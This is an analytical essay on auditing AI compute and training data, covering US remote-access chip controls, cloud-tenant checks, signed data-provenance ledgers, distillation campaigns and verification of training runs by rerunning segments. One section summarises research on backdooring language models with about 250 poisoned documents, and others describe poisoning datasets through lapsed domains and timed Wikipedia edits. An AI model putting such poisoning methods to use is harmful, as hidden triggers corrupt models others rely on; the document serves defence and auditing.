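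### The end of the Data Center Validated End User programme

The rule also ended a scheme that had been a useful source of records. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had opened the bureau's programme for pre-approved foreign buyers to data centres, to "cultivate trusted ecosystems" for the use of advanced chips. Approved data centres could receive chips without a licence for each shipment, in exchange for keeping inventory logs and reporting twice a year.

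The general validated end user programme continues, but the data-centre version no longer exists. The new checks focus on who a data centre's customers are, so BIS would have to require inventory logs in individual licences to keep receiving them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already asked for something similar for certain chips bound for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for these exports in January. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A licence for a Malaysian data centre could require the same list, with the number of chips each user rents.

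### What 758 H100s can do

The threshold comes to about 758 H100s. How much work they can do depends on the numbers they work with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. Its TPP is the same either way, because the measure multiplies speed by bit length. In 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would perform:

758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

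With 8-bit numbers, the total would be about 4.7 × 10²⁴. The table compares the 16-bit total with estimates for well-known models. OpenAI and Meta published the figures for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, and Epoch AI estimated those for GPT-4 and Grok 4. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens.

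| Model | Estimated training operations | Time needed on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 12 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

DeepSeek's own figures give a slightly longer time for V3. The company reported using 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Supplying those hours would take 758 chips about five months. The total covers only the final training run, not the earlier experiments.

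A tenant who stays under the threshold therefore cannot rent enough chips at one site to train a leading model of 2025, but can train something like DeepSeek-V3. WilmerHale call the threshold notably low and point out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. That is fair from the point of view of a cloud firm, for which 95 servers is not an unusual order. A tenant just under the threshold can also adapt existing models and run them for customers.

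The limit also applies to computing capacity rather than the total amount of computing done. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, while one that rents 750 for a year stays under it and does well over a hundred times as much computing.

### Checking customers against capacity

An auditor of the Singaporean cloud firm should start by taking the customer list from the billing system, because a list from the sales team could leave somebody out. For each large customer, the auditor looks up the owners, directors and ultimate parent. If a customer is a broker, it should name its own tenants, or the cloud firm should treat all the capacity that broker rents as unexplained. The auditor then reads the contracts to see what each customer said it would do with the chips and whether it may resell access to them.

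Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a tenant's declared use with its line of business. A biological research laboratory that suddenly uses an unusual amount of computing power, for example, should be asked why. They would limit such checks to customers who use more than a set number of GPU-hours per quarter, and revise that threshold regularly so that the checks don't gradually extend to every customer.

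One proposal is for cloud firms to calculate each customer's total operations from allocation logs, bills and usage records, and report the totals twice a year. If a firm can't measure utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reached, it can multiply the billed chip-hours by the peak speed and an assumed utilisation. At 40%, a tenant with 800 H100s performs about 8 × 10²³ 16-bit operations in 30 days. If actual utilisation were 20%, this estimate would be twice the true figure.

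Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the November rule. Their totals suit a limit on computing work, but an auditor applying the rule also needs to know the largest number of chips each customer could use at once, including any it reserved but left idle. A six-month total could hide a week in which a customer had 2,000 chips.

The next step is to see whether the hours add up. The Malaysian company's 1,250 servers can deliver 900,000 server-hours in 30 days. Suppose the company billed tenants for 562,500 of these and reports that the servers were otherwise idle. If a busy server draws 8 kilowatts and an idle one 2, they should have used:

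562,500 × 8 + 337,500 × 2 = 5,175,000 kilowatt-hours

But the meters on the racks show 6.9 million kilowatt-hours. A server uses 6 kilowatt-hours more per hour when working than when idle, so the extra 1,725,000 would account for 287,500 unbilled server-hours, or almost 3,200 H100s running all month. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as training its own model or giving a tenant a free trial, but it should be able to produce the allocation logs for that work. If it can't, somebody has probably been using the chips without recording it.

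The readings should come from the racks, because the building's main meter also includes the cooling. Even then, the check is rough and would miss 95 unbilled servers if the auditor's figures for busy and idle power were both half a kilowatt too high. An inspector looking for a single tenant just over the threshold has to rely on the allocation logs.

### Accounts that belong together

A tenant can also stay under the threshold by opening several accounts. Three companies that each rent 300 H100s look unremarkable, but if they share a parent company, it has access to 14.2 million TPP. The auditor can search for accounts that share a director, a bank account or a telephone number, or that always start and stop together. Heavy network traffic between the accounts' servers is probably the best clue, since unrelated customers have little reason to exchange data thousands of times a minute.

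None of this works if the accounts are with different cloud firms. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the firms share information, as banks do to detect fraud. But cloud firms compete for the same tenants and may not want to show each other their customer lists. They could instead report each tenant's ultimate parent and number of chips to BIS or an independent body, which would warn them only when a parent's total looked too high. The rule's threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, so a high total might not be a violation, but the warning would give the firms a reason to ask whether the tenant had connected the sites.

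### What a cloud firm can see without reading a customer's work

A cloud firm can learn a good deal about a tenant without opening its files. The firm knows who pays, where users log in from, and which chips it assigned to the tenant and for how long. It can also measure the electricity each server uses and the amount of data that enters and leaves.

These measurements can suggest what the chips are being used for. In a large training run, hundreds of chips usually work in sync for weeks, constantly exchange data and periodically save a copy of the model. Chips used to answer the public's questions are busier when people are awake, and small groups of them can work independently. The firm can tell the two uses apart fairly often, though a tenant could try to disguise a training run by adding pauses or meaningless work, which would waste some computing time.

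If the firm rents out whole servers and leaves the tenant to install all the software, it loses the detailed usage figures but still has its power meters and network switches. Login addresses are weak evidence of a tenant's location in any case, because the tenant can route its connection through another country. Its staff could also carry the training data to the site on hard drives, so that little of it crosses the network.

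The firm can't learn from any of this who will own the model, or whether it is for drug research or weapons design. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may need rather little computing power. An audit of only the big tenants would miss them.

### The case for controlling remote access

BIS argues that companies would otherwise get around its chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. It describes the control as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This seems right as far as the purpose goes, since if the United States doesn't want a Chinese company to train a model on 10,000 H100s, it makes little difference whether the chips are in Hangzhou or Kuala Lumpur.

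Yet renting has one advantage over smuggling for the United States, because a cloud firm can close a tenant's account in minutes, whereas nobody can recall a server that has reached China. If BIS refused nearly all applications, some tenants would probably turn to smugglers. BIS says it will consider each application individually, so it could license a tenant with known owners and require the data centre to report the tenant's usage. Chinese companies would still get computing power, but BIS would know how much they were using.

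### The case against it

Some objections concern the rule's legal basis. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. The act would give BIS explicit power over remote access, but it has not become law. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule, and notes that BIS itself advocated for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. If a court struck down the new control, BIS could still restrict cloud access as a condition of an export licence, which Avellar and Grunewald say it can already do. Those conditions would cover only chips that need a licence.

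Cloud firms also stand to lose business. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, a Malaysian company renting 5,000 H100s to Chinese tenants would earn about $88 million a year. It may have borrowed against that income, and it can't easily find new tenants by February. Lenders now have a reason to examine the tenants too. Katten recommends that lenders check export compliance before lending and treat a breach as a possible default. Lenders may get answers that a supplier can't, because they can call in the loan.

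The customers might go to other suppliers. A data centre that wants Chinese tenants could buy Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. American companies would lose the sale, and BIS could no longer monitor the work. How soon this could happen depends on when Huawei can make enough chips for customers outside China. At present, a tenant that needs thousands of fast chips in one place has few alternatives.

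Privacy is a concern even for tenants with no connection to China. A German company that rents chips in Singapore may have to disclose its owners and its plans for a model so that an American exporter can satisfy BIS. Avellar and Grunewald describe audits of rented capacity as relatively invasive. Most of the intrusion is avoidable because BIS needs the parent company's name and the number of chips but has no obvious need for the tenant's code, data or prices. For a tenant well below the threshold, a statement of ownership should be enough.

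### Malaysia's disclosure rules

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures should help a government that doesn't know who is importing the chips.

An auditor can also check the two figures against each other. The company in the Malaysian example should need about 10 megawatts for its 1,250 servers at full load, before cooling. If it uses only 3 megawatts, many of the servers are idle or somewhere else. If it reports 200 servers and uses 10 megawatts, it has undeclared equipment.

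Neither figure shows who rents the chips, so a data centre full of Chinese tenants could file the same report as one full of Malaysian banks. Malaysia could also ask for the capacity rented to each ultimate parent company, though it has less reason than the United States to want this information, because Chinese tenants help pay for its data centres. It could at least make the power figures hard to falsify by getting them from the electricity company, which has its own meters and bills for every kilowatt-hour.

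## Tracing training data from its source to the training run

Power meters and customer lists can show who is using a data centre's chips and how heavily, but not what data the tenant is training on. Data has no serial number, so an auditor depends on a record that each holder adds to when the data changes hands. If nobody started that record at the source, rebuilding it later is very hard because the steps before training rewrite, merge and delete the files.

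### What to write down at each handoff

A useful entry gives the source of the data, the date of collection, the licence and what it permits, any security marking, and what the last holder did to the file. It also includes a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the file's contents. A common type has 64 characters, whatever the file's size. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

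The giver lists the hashes and terms in a document called a manifest and signs it with a private key, as a chip does in attestation. The receiver recalculates the hashes from the copy that arrived and, if they match, signs the manifest too. The signatures prevent the giver from later claiming to have sent a different file and the receiver from claiming not to have seen the terms.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends a similar system. Developers would keep the data's history in a signed ledger whose entries can be added but not changed. Whoever revises a file would sign the revision, and each lasting change to the data would become a new entry. Software would check the database's certificate before every training run, and if the check failed, the developer would abort the run and audit the database.

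A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone signed for it. A pirated book, or a web page that somebody tampered with before then, can still match its hash.

### One article on its way to the training set

Suppose a publisher licenses 50,000 engineering articles to an AI developer until the end of 2027 for training one named model. One of the articles is about pump seals.

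| Step | What happens to the article | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The publisher sends a PDF | Licence, hash and both signatures |
| Text extraction | Software turns the PDF into plain text and drops two diagrams | Hash of the text, linked to the hash of the PDF |
| Labelling | A freelancer writes five questions and answers about the article | A new entry that names the article as the source and repeats its terms |
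| Filtering | Software removes an advert and an email address | New hash and the filtering rule |
| Removing duplicates | Software finds the same article on a website and keeps one copy | Which copy it kept, and the sources of both |
| Mixing | Software cuts the text up, joins it to other documents and shuffles the result | A document number for each piece, or the code and settings to repeat the mixing |

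The steps up to filtering change the file, but each new version can include a reference to the previous one. Removing duplicates can break that link, even when everyone acts honestly. Suppose a developer has two copies of an article about pump seals, one licensed from a publisher and one taken from a website. If the software keeps the website copy, the article enters the training set with no record of the licence. When the licence ends, the developer deletes everything that came from the publisher, but the article stays in. To prevent this, the ledger should list every known source of a duplicate, and the publisher's terms should apply to whichever copy is kept.

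Hashes find such duplicates only if the copies are identical. The website's version probably has different line breaks, and therefore a different hash. An auditor can instead search for long runs of the same words, but that fails if somebody has paraphrased the article.

Mixing also makes data harder to trace. A block of training text might contain the end of the pump article, a recipe and part of a court judgment, so its hash matches none of theirs. The developer may also use some sources three times and only a tenth of others. If the developer has kept the mixing code, the settings and the number that started the random shuffle, an auditor can rebuild a few blocks from the listed files and compare the hashes, which takes little computing power. Proving that the training run used those blocks requires a separate check of the run.

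### How reliable the licence records are

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes the most extensive public audit of training data known at the time. The audit covered the licences, sources and lineage of 1,858 datasets in 44 collections, which experts chose because developers used them widely. The datasets were for fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training that shapes how a model responds to instructions.

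Popular sites for sharing datasets omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50% in the licences they did list. Many datasets also carried licences written for software, which may leave it unclear whether someone can train a model on the data. An auditor should therefore check the licence shown on a download page against the original.

The audit is now three years old and covered small, curated datasets rather than the huge web crawls used in the first stage of training. The same group turned to web crawls in 2024 and examined about 14,000 websites. Within a year, new restrictions on crawlers had closed off roughly 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The record needs the date each page was copied and the site's terms on that date, to show whether the site allowed the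 copying.

### Altered data entering the chain

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain lapse, a stranger can buy the domain and put something else there. The NSA, CISA and FBI estimate that about $1,000 often buys enough control of such a dataset to affect a model, and for one dataset $60 can be enough. The best defence is for the curator to publish a hash of each image so that developers can discard any download that doesn't match. This also discards some harmless images, such as those a site has resized.

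Hashes are less useful for Wikipedia because someone can tamper with the data before it is hashed. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so someone can make false edits just before a page is copied, leaving volunteers too little time to undo them first. The agencies cite an estimate that as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia is at risk. They suggest randomising the order in which Wikipedia copies its pages, or freezing edits long enough for review.

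A general web crawl has no curator and no original version to compare it with. A developer can require that many different websites carry the same image and caption before trusting the pair, so an attacker would have to tamper with all of them. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled data for now. That is reasonable for an army training a model to recognise aircraft, but a company building a general chatbot has no obvious substitute for the web.

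Surprisingly few altered documents can be enough to affect a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish.

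The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into each training set. Adding 100 documents didn't create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

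An auditor is unlikely to find so few documents by sampling. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. If the average document is 1,000 tokens long, that is 260 million documents, of which 250 are bad. Reading 10,000 at random would give about a 1% chance of finding a bad one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 3 million.

Testing the finished model may not help either, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger would probably see nothing wrong. In further experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, but the model behaved normally without the trigger and even with a similar-looking one.

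There are reasons to be cautious about the figure of 250. Today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and a backdoor that produces gibberish is less harmful than, say, one that secretly sabotages computer code. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training set, whereas an attacker has to get them past the developer's filters. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data could weaken the German backdoor, though how much depended on how they had mixed in the altered text.

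They got a similar result in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model answer harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The number of altered examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Detailed records are also most practical for fine-tuning data. If a few contractors write a set of 50,000 examples, each example can carry its writer's signature, so an auditor who finds a bad one can pull everything else that person wrote. For a web crawl, a record of the site and the date is probably the best anyone can do.

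### Restricted data copied out

A hash doesn't reveal copying, because the copy has the same hash. The owner has to notice an unusual download in the access logs or find the data somewhere it shouldn't be. To make leaked data easier to recognize, the owner can add a few invented records to each recipient's version, such as a patient who doesn't exist, and use different ones for each recipient. If one of these records turns up in someone else's dataset, the owner knows whose version leaked.

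A labelling contractor is an attractive target because it holds material from several developers. In April 2026, Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and scientists to help train AI models, confirmed a breach through LiteLLM, an open-source software tool. An extortion group posted samples of what it said was stolen data, including videos that seemed to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* reports that a Mercor spokesperson did not comment on whether anyone had accessed customer or contractor data. With a manifest for each client, Mercor could have listed the exposed files, and clients could have searched for copies later.

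Contractors may also sell data to more than one client. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that the founders of two other data companies, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The critics may have commercial motives. Whether such a sale is wrong depends on what rights earlier clients reserved in their contracts. Hashes would show whether Mercor had sold the same file twice, but not whether a freelancer had written nearly the same answer for two clients.

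Data can also spread too widely within a company. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) describes a programme that recorded employees' activity at work in detail to improve Meta's AI. Meta halted it in June after the data became visible across the company. A monitor on outgoing internet traffic would not have detected this, so an auditor needs to check who inside the company can open each file.

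### Data used beyond its permission

A developer can have a lawful copy of a file and still use it in a way the owner never agreed to. In the pump example, the licence covers one named model. If the developer also trains a second model on the article, the file itself is unchanged, so the misuse shows only if somebody compares the second model's manifest with the licence. Software can do this in minutes when both exist.

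Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 books. Authors had accused the company of downloading them from pirate libraries. That June, a judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that this did not excuse keeping a library of pirated ones. An auditor would need a receipt to tell a bought book from a pirated one, because the text in a training set doesn't show how it was obtained.

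Security markings extend further than most licence terms. Under the agencies' guidance, an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as the data that went into it. On a strict reading, one secret report in a training set of a million public ones makes everything the model produces secret. A defence ministry should therefore sort its documents by marking before mixing them, because there is no reliable way to remove a single report from a trained model.

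### Answers harvested from other companies' models

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but they generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to build a competing model.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in ordinary use. They stood out as a group because they sent variations of the same prompt, and some shared payment methods and were active at the same times. When Anthropic released a new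 model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic allegedly moved to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven China-based labs and two further ways of obtaining answers. Some labs bought transcripts from companies that resell access to American models and often save their users' conversations without telling them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi allegedly passed their own users' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. The conversations included names, email addresses and company data. According to 24tv.ua's *Афера десятилетия*, Anthropic counted over 12.1 million such requests from DeepSeek in two weeks of July 2026, about 80 times the number of exchanges it had attributed to DeepSeek in February.

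An auditor at the lab that buys a transcript should ask how the seller got it. A signed manifest from the reseller would establish only who sold it, so the auditor also needs evidence that the user agreed and that the model's owner allowed training. If a model gives another model's name as its own, that is weaker evidence of training on such transcripts than it seems, because the model could have learned the name from the large amount of chatbot text on the web.

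The US government has made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and claims they have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs in the advisory, such as accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately.

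Some of the advisory's dates conflict. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when R1 and V3 were already public. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the error, if it is one, shows why a claim about the origin of training data needs dated records to support it. Anthropic also competes with the labs it accuses, and it has published totals and methods rather than logs that an outsider could check.

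Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that American AI companies also face many accusations of taking data without permission. That doesn't excuse fraudulent accounts, but it is awkward for a company to demand records from others that it hasn't kept itself.

The agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. This advice deserves some caution because it deliberately puts altered data into someone else's supply chain, and if the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer unknowingly gets worse answers. A company should therefore log which answers it altered and give customers a way to appeal.

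### Sixty hard drives on a flight to Malaysia

Huang and Lin (2025), in *Chinese AI firms ship hard drives abroad to dodge chip curbs*, report that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and the plan was to build a model there and bring it home. (Some outlets gave a total of 4.8 petabytes, apparently by reading 80 terabytes as the size of each drive. No conventional hard drive on sale at the time held that much.)

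According to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases*, the engineers flew the data abroad because sending it over the internet could have taken months. At 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes would take 74 days. They had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data in China because big changes would be difficult once it was abroad.

Nothing in the report suggests that the data was stolen or tampered with. Regulators needed to know who was using the chips. According to the Journal, as quoted by Slashdot, layers of intermediaries made it unclear whether anyone had broken US rules. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025) reported the Malaysian government's response that June.

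A record of the drives could have helped answer that question. A data centre could ask visitors to declare the drives they bring, name the owner and list the contents, without reading any files itself. A tenant that claims to be a Singaporean software company would have to explain why a firm in Beijing owns its data. Checking what leaves is harder, because a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and would fit easily on one of the 60 drives.

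### What developers have to disclose

The European Union imposes the broadest disclosure duty. According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025. They fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before they put a model on the EU market. The template begins with the provider, the model, and the types and overall size of the data.

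The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline", and it does ask for little detail. One of the size options for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a range far too wide for an auditor to check against other records. Large providers list the top 10% of the websites they crawled, measured by the amount of content. For licensed data, they need only confirm that they have licences and name the types of content. The publisher of the pump article already knows that the developer licenses text, so it would learn nothing new from the summary.

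The summary is still useful for catching a false statement, though it can't replace a ledger. If a provider reports using no user data and a whistleblower produces chat logs from the training set, regulators can compare the logs with a signed-off document.

The 2025 guidance from the US and allied agencies recommends much more detail but isn't binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of national security systems to review the guidance. A military buyer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. The guidance suggests that buyers require suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no data they know to be compromised. A supplier that never checked its data could honestly certify this, so the buyer should also use the contract to require the supplier to state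 what it checked.

A standard clause in US defence contracts requires contractors to protect sensitive defence information and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Other clauses limit what contractors may do with technical data that has restrictive markings. These clauses cover copying and misuse better than poisoning, and they don't by themselves require a history of each training file. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI that covers data poisoning and other supply-chain risks, and allows the framework to be applied to contractors through procurement rules.

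### Trade secrets and cost

Developers have good reason to keep some of this information private. The proportions in a training mixture can take months of experiments to find, and a competitor could copy them in an afternoon. A list of every crawled website would also show anyone who wanted to plant altered text where to put it. ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* explains that the EU template takes account of trade secrets. But the same secrecy also protects a developer that has used pirated books, and a publisher can't enforce a licence if it can't find out where its articles went.

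The developer can disclose different amounts of information to different parties. An auditor could read the ledger on the developer's premises and report only whether the files and permissions match. A publisher could submit its own archive and learn how many of its articles are in the training set, without seeing anyone else's. The developer could also deposit a hash of the whole manifest with a regulator before training. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but the developer couldn't secretly rewrite the manifest after a complaint.

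The cost depends mainly on when the record starts. At an assumed 500 bytes per entry, a record of a billion documents takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a single cheap drive. Software can calculate the hashes while copying the files, which it would do anyway. Human review is more expensive. If checking the licence and history of one dataset takes four hours, checking 1,858 would take about four people a year. A big developer could easily afford the salaries, but a university group might drop the project because of them.

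Old data is the hardest to trace, since a developer may have years of web crawls with no record of the sites' terms or of earlier filtering. Requiring a full history for all of it would force developers to discard much of it. A more sensible rule would require complete records for new data and for anything licensed, private or security-marked, and let developers label the rest "origin unknown". A hospital could then refuse to buy a model trained on such data, while a company that wants recipe suggestions might accept one.

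## Checking a training run against the declared chips and data

A data ledger can list every file without showing which ones the developer trained on, and a chip register doesn't show what the chips computed. The training run is the last point in the chain and brings together chips, computing power and data, so an auditor can check the records against each other there.

Suppose a developer rents all 10,000 H100s in the Malaysian data centre for 30 days. It declares that it trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 16-bit numbers. The model is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token. The auditor can work out whether the chips could have done this training in 30 days, then repeat small parts of the run to check whether the results match.

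### Whether the work fits the chips

The rule of six operations per parameter per token follows from how training works. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much again. The declared run therefore needed:

6 × 100 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

At peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 2.56 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so the declaration implies 35% utilisation. Large runs commonly reach 30% to 50%, so the figure is plausible.

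But 50% would also be plausible. At that rate, the chips would have done 3.8 × 10²⁴ more operations than the developer declared, slightly more than the estimated total for training DeepSeek-V3. The developer could have used those operations to train a second model and blamed the missing time on poor efficiency. The table shows what other declarations would imply for the same 30 days.

| Declared run | Implied utilisation | What to ask |
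|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, 15 trillion tokens | 35% | Nothing, on this figure alone |
| 10,000 chips, 5 trillion tokens | 12% | What the chips did for the rest of the month |
| 4,000 chips, 15 trillion tokens | 88% | Which other chips did some of the work |

Without other evidence, a discrepancy becomes informative at about a factor of two. The auditor can detect smaller discrepancies by timing part of the run. If the developer's code reaches 36% utilization on these chips, an average of 35% over the whole run leaves only a little time for breakdowns and for saving copies of the model. A gap of 10% would then be worth asking about, since it amounts to 720,000 chip-hours, about a quarter of the total DeepSeek reported for V3. An honest developer might have lost that much to hardware faults, but its fault log should show them.

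The auditor also has to confirm the number format, because the H100 has a higher peak speed in 8-bit format, and the same model would account for only 18% of that peak.

Many recent models, unlike dense ones, use only some of their parameters for each token. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. The formula should use the active number, because using the total would overstate the work by a factor of about 33. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. Generating the answers can take a lot of chip time, so the developer should declare that time separately.

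A developer could also train an existing model a little further and declare the result as a month's training. *AWM*, a paper on model fingerprints, proposes comparing two models' weight matrices to tell whether one was derived from the other or trained from scratch. The method needs no further training, but heavy retraining or removing parts of the model makes the comparison harder.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a broader version, called compute accounting, for international agreements. A data centre's operator registers everything its chips do, lets a verifier check the entries, and argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The developer with the 10,000 H100s would fail this standard if it could explain only half of their chip-hours for the month.

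### Rerunning part of the run

The arithmetic can't show that the developer used the declared data, or even that it trained the declared model. Checking this requires someone to repeat some of the work. Koopmanschap and Barten credit a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit with the idea of proving what a training run did while keeping its contents private, and also cite it for rerunning declared work. In the same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud studied how to prove which data a model was trained on.

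Before the run begins, the developer has to record the code, the settings and the seed, which is the number used to start the random-number generator. During training, it logs the order of the data and regularly saves a snapshot, which is a copy of the weights and other values needed to resume training. It immediately gives the auditor a hash of each snapshot, so that it can't later replace the snapshot undetected.

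One snapshot of the example model takes up 1.4 terabytes at 14 bytes per parameter, a common figure. Saving one every ten minutes for 30 days produces 4,320 snapshots, or about 6 petabytes. The auditor picks a ten-minute segment at random, loads the snapshot taken at its start, reruns the training on the logged data and compares the result with the next snapshot. The data must also match the signed manifests.

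If the developer used undeclared data in 5% of the segments, rerunning 59 random segments gives the auditor a 95% chance of picking at least one that used it. This takes about 98,000 chip-hours, or 1.4% of the original run. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost around $200,000, compared with $14.4 million for the original run. Less frequent snapshots would save storage but make each segment longer and more expensive to repeat.

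The sample is much less likely to catch a small addition. If an insider slipped 250 poisoned documents into a single segment, the auditor would have a 1.4% chance of choosing that segment. Reruns are therefore better suited to checking whether a developer trained on a large forbidden dataset, and someone worried about poisoning should still check the files before training.

The auditor also needs to check the first snapshot, because otherwise the developer could start from a model it had already trained in secret. The auditor can do this by regenerating the starting weights from the recorded seed. To fake a whole run afterwards, the developer would then have to find a series of snapshots that led from those weights to the finished model, and the obvious way to get one is to do the training.

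### Getting the same result twice

A rerun can produce slightly different numbers even if the developer was honest. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions can affect the answer. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million from 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. A training run performs so many additions, across so many chips, that a different order soon changes the weights.

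Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that commercial language models can give different answers to the same prompt even when set to always choose the most probable next token. An auditor who wants exact matches has to remove this variation, which may come simply from how many requests the server handles at once.

Experiments since then make exact matches look more achievable. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests of models in dozens of hardware and software setups. In nearly every case, repeating a test in the same setup gave results that were identical to the last bit. Results differed between setups in consistent ways, so an auditor might be able to identify a developer's setup from the output. But these tests covered inference, in which a finished model answers prompts. Training on thousands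 of chips involves more sums and more communication between machines, so there are more places where the order of calculations could vary.

The auditor also needs the right chips and software. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), exact repetition requires GPUs of the same architecture with the same number of processing units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and the same version of the software toolkit. The server version of the H100 has 132 SMs and the plug-in card has fewer, so an auditor who used the cards to save money might get a mismatch from an honest run. Someone would have to keep the old software for as long as an audit was possible.

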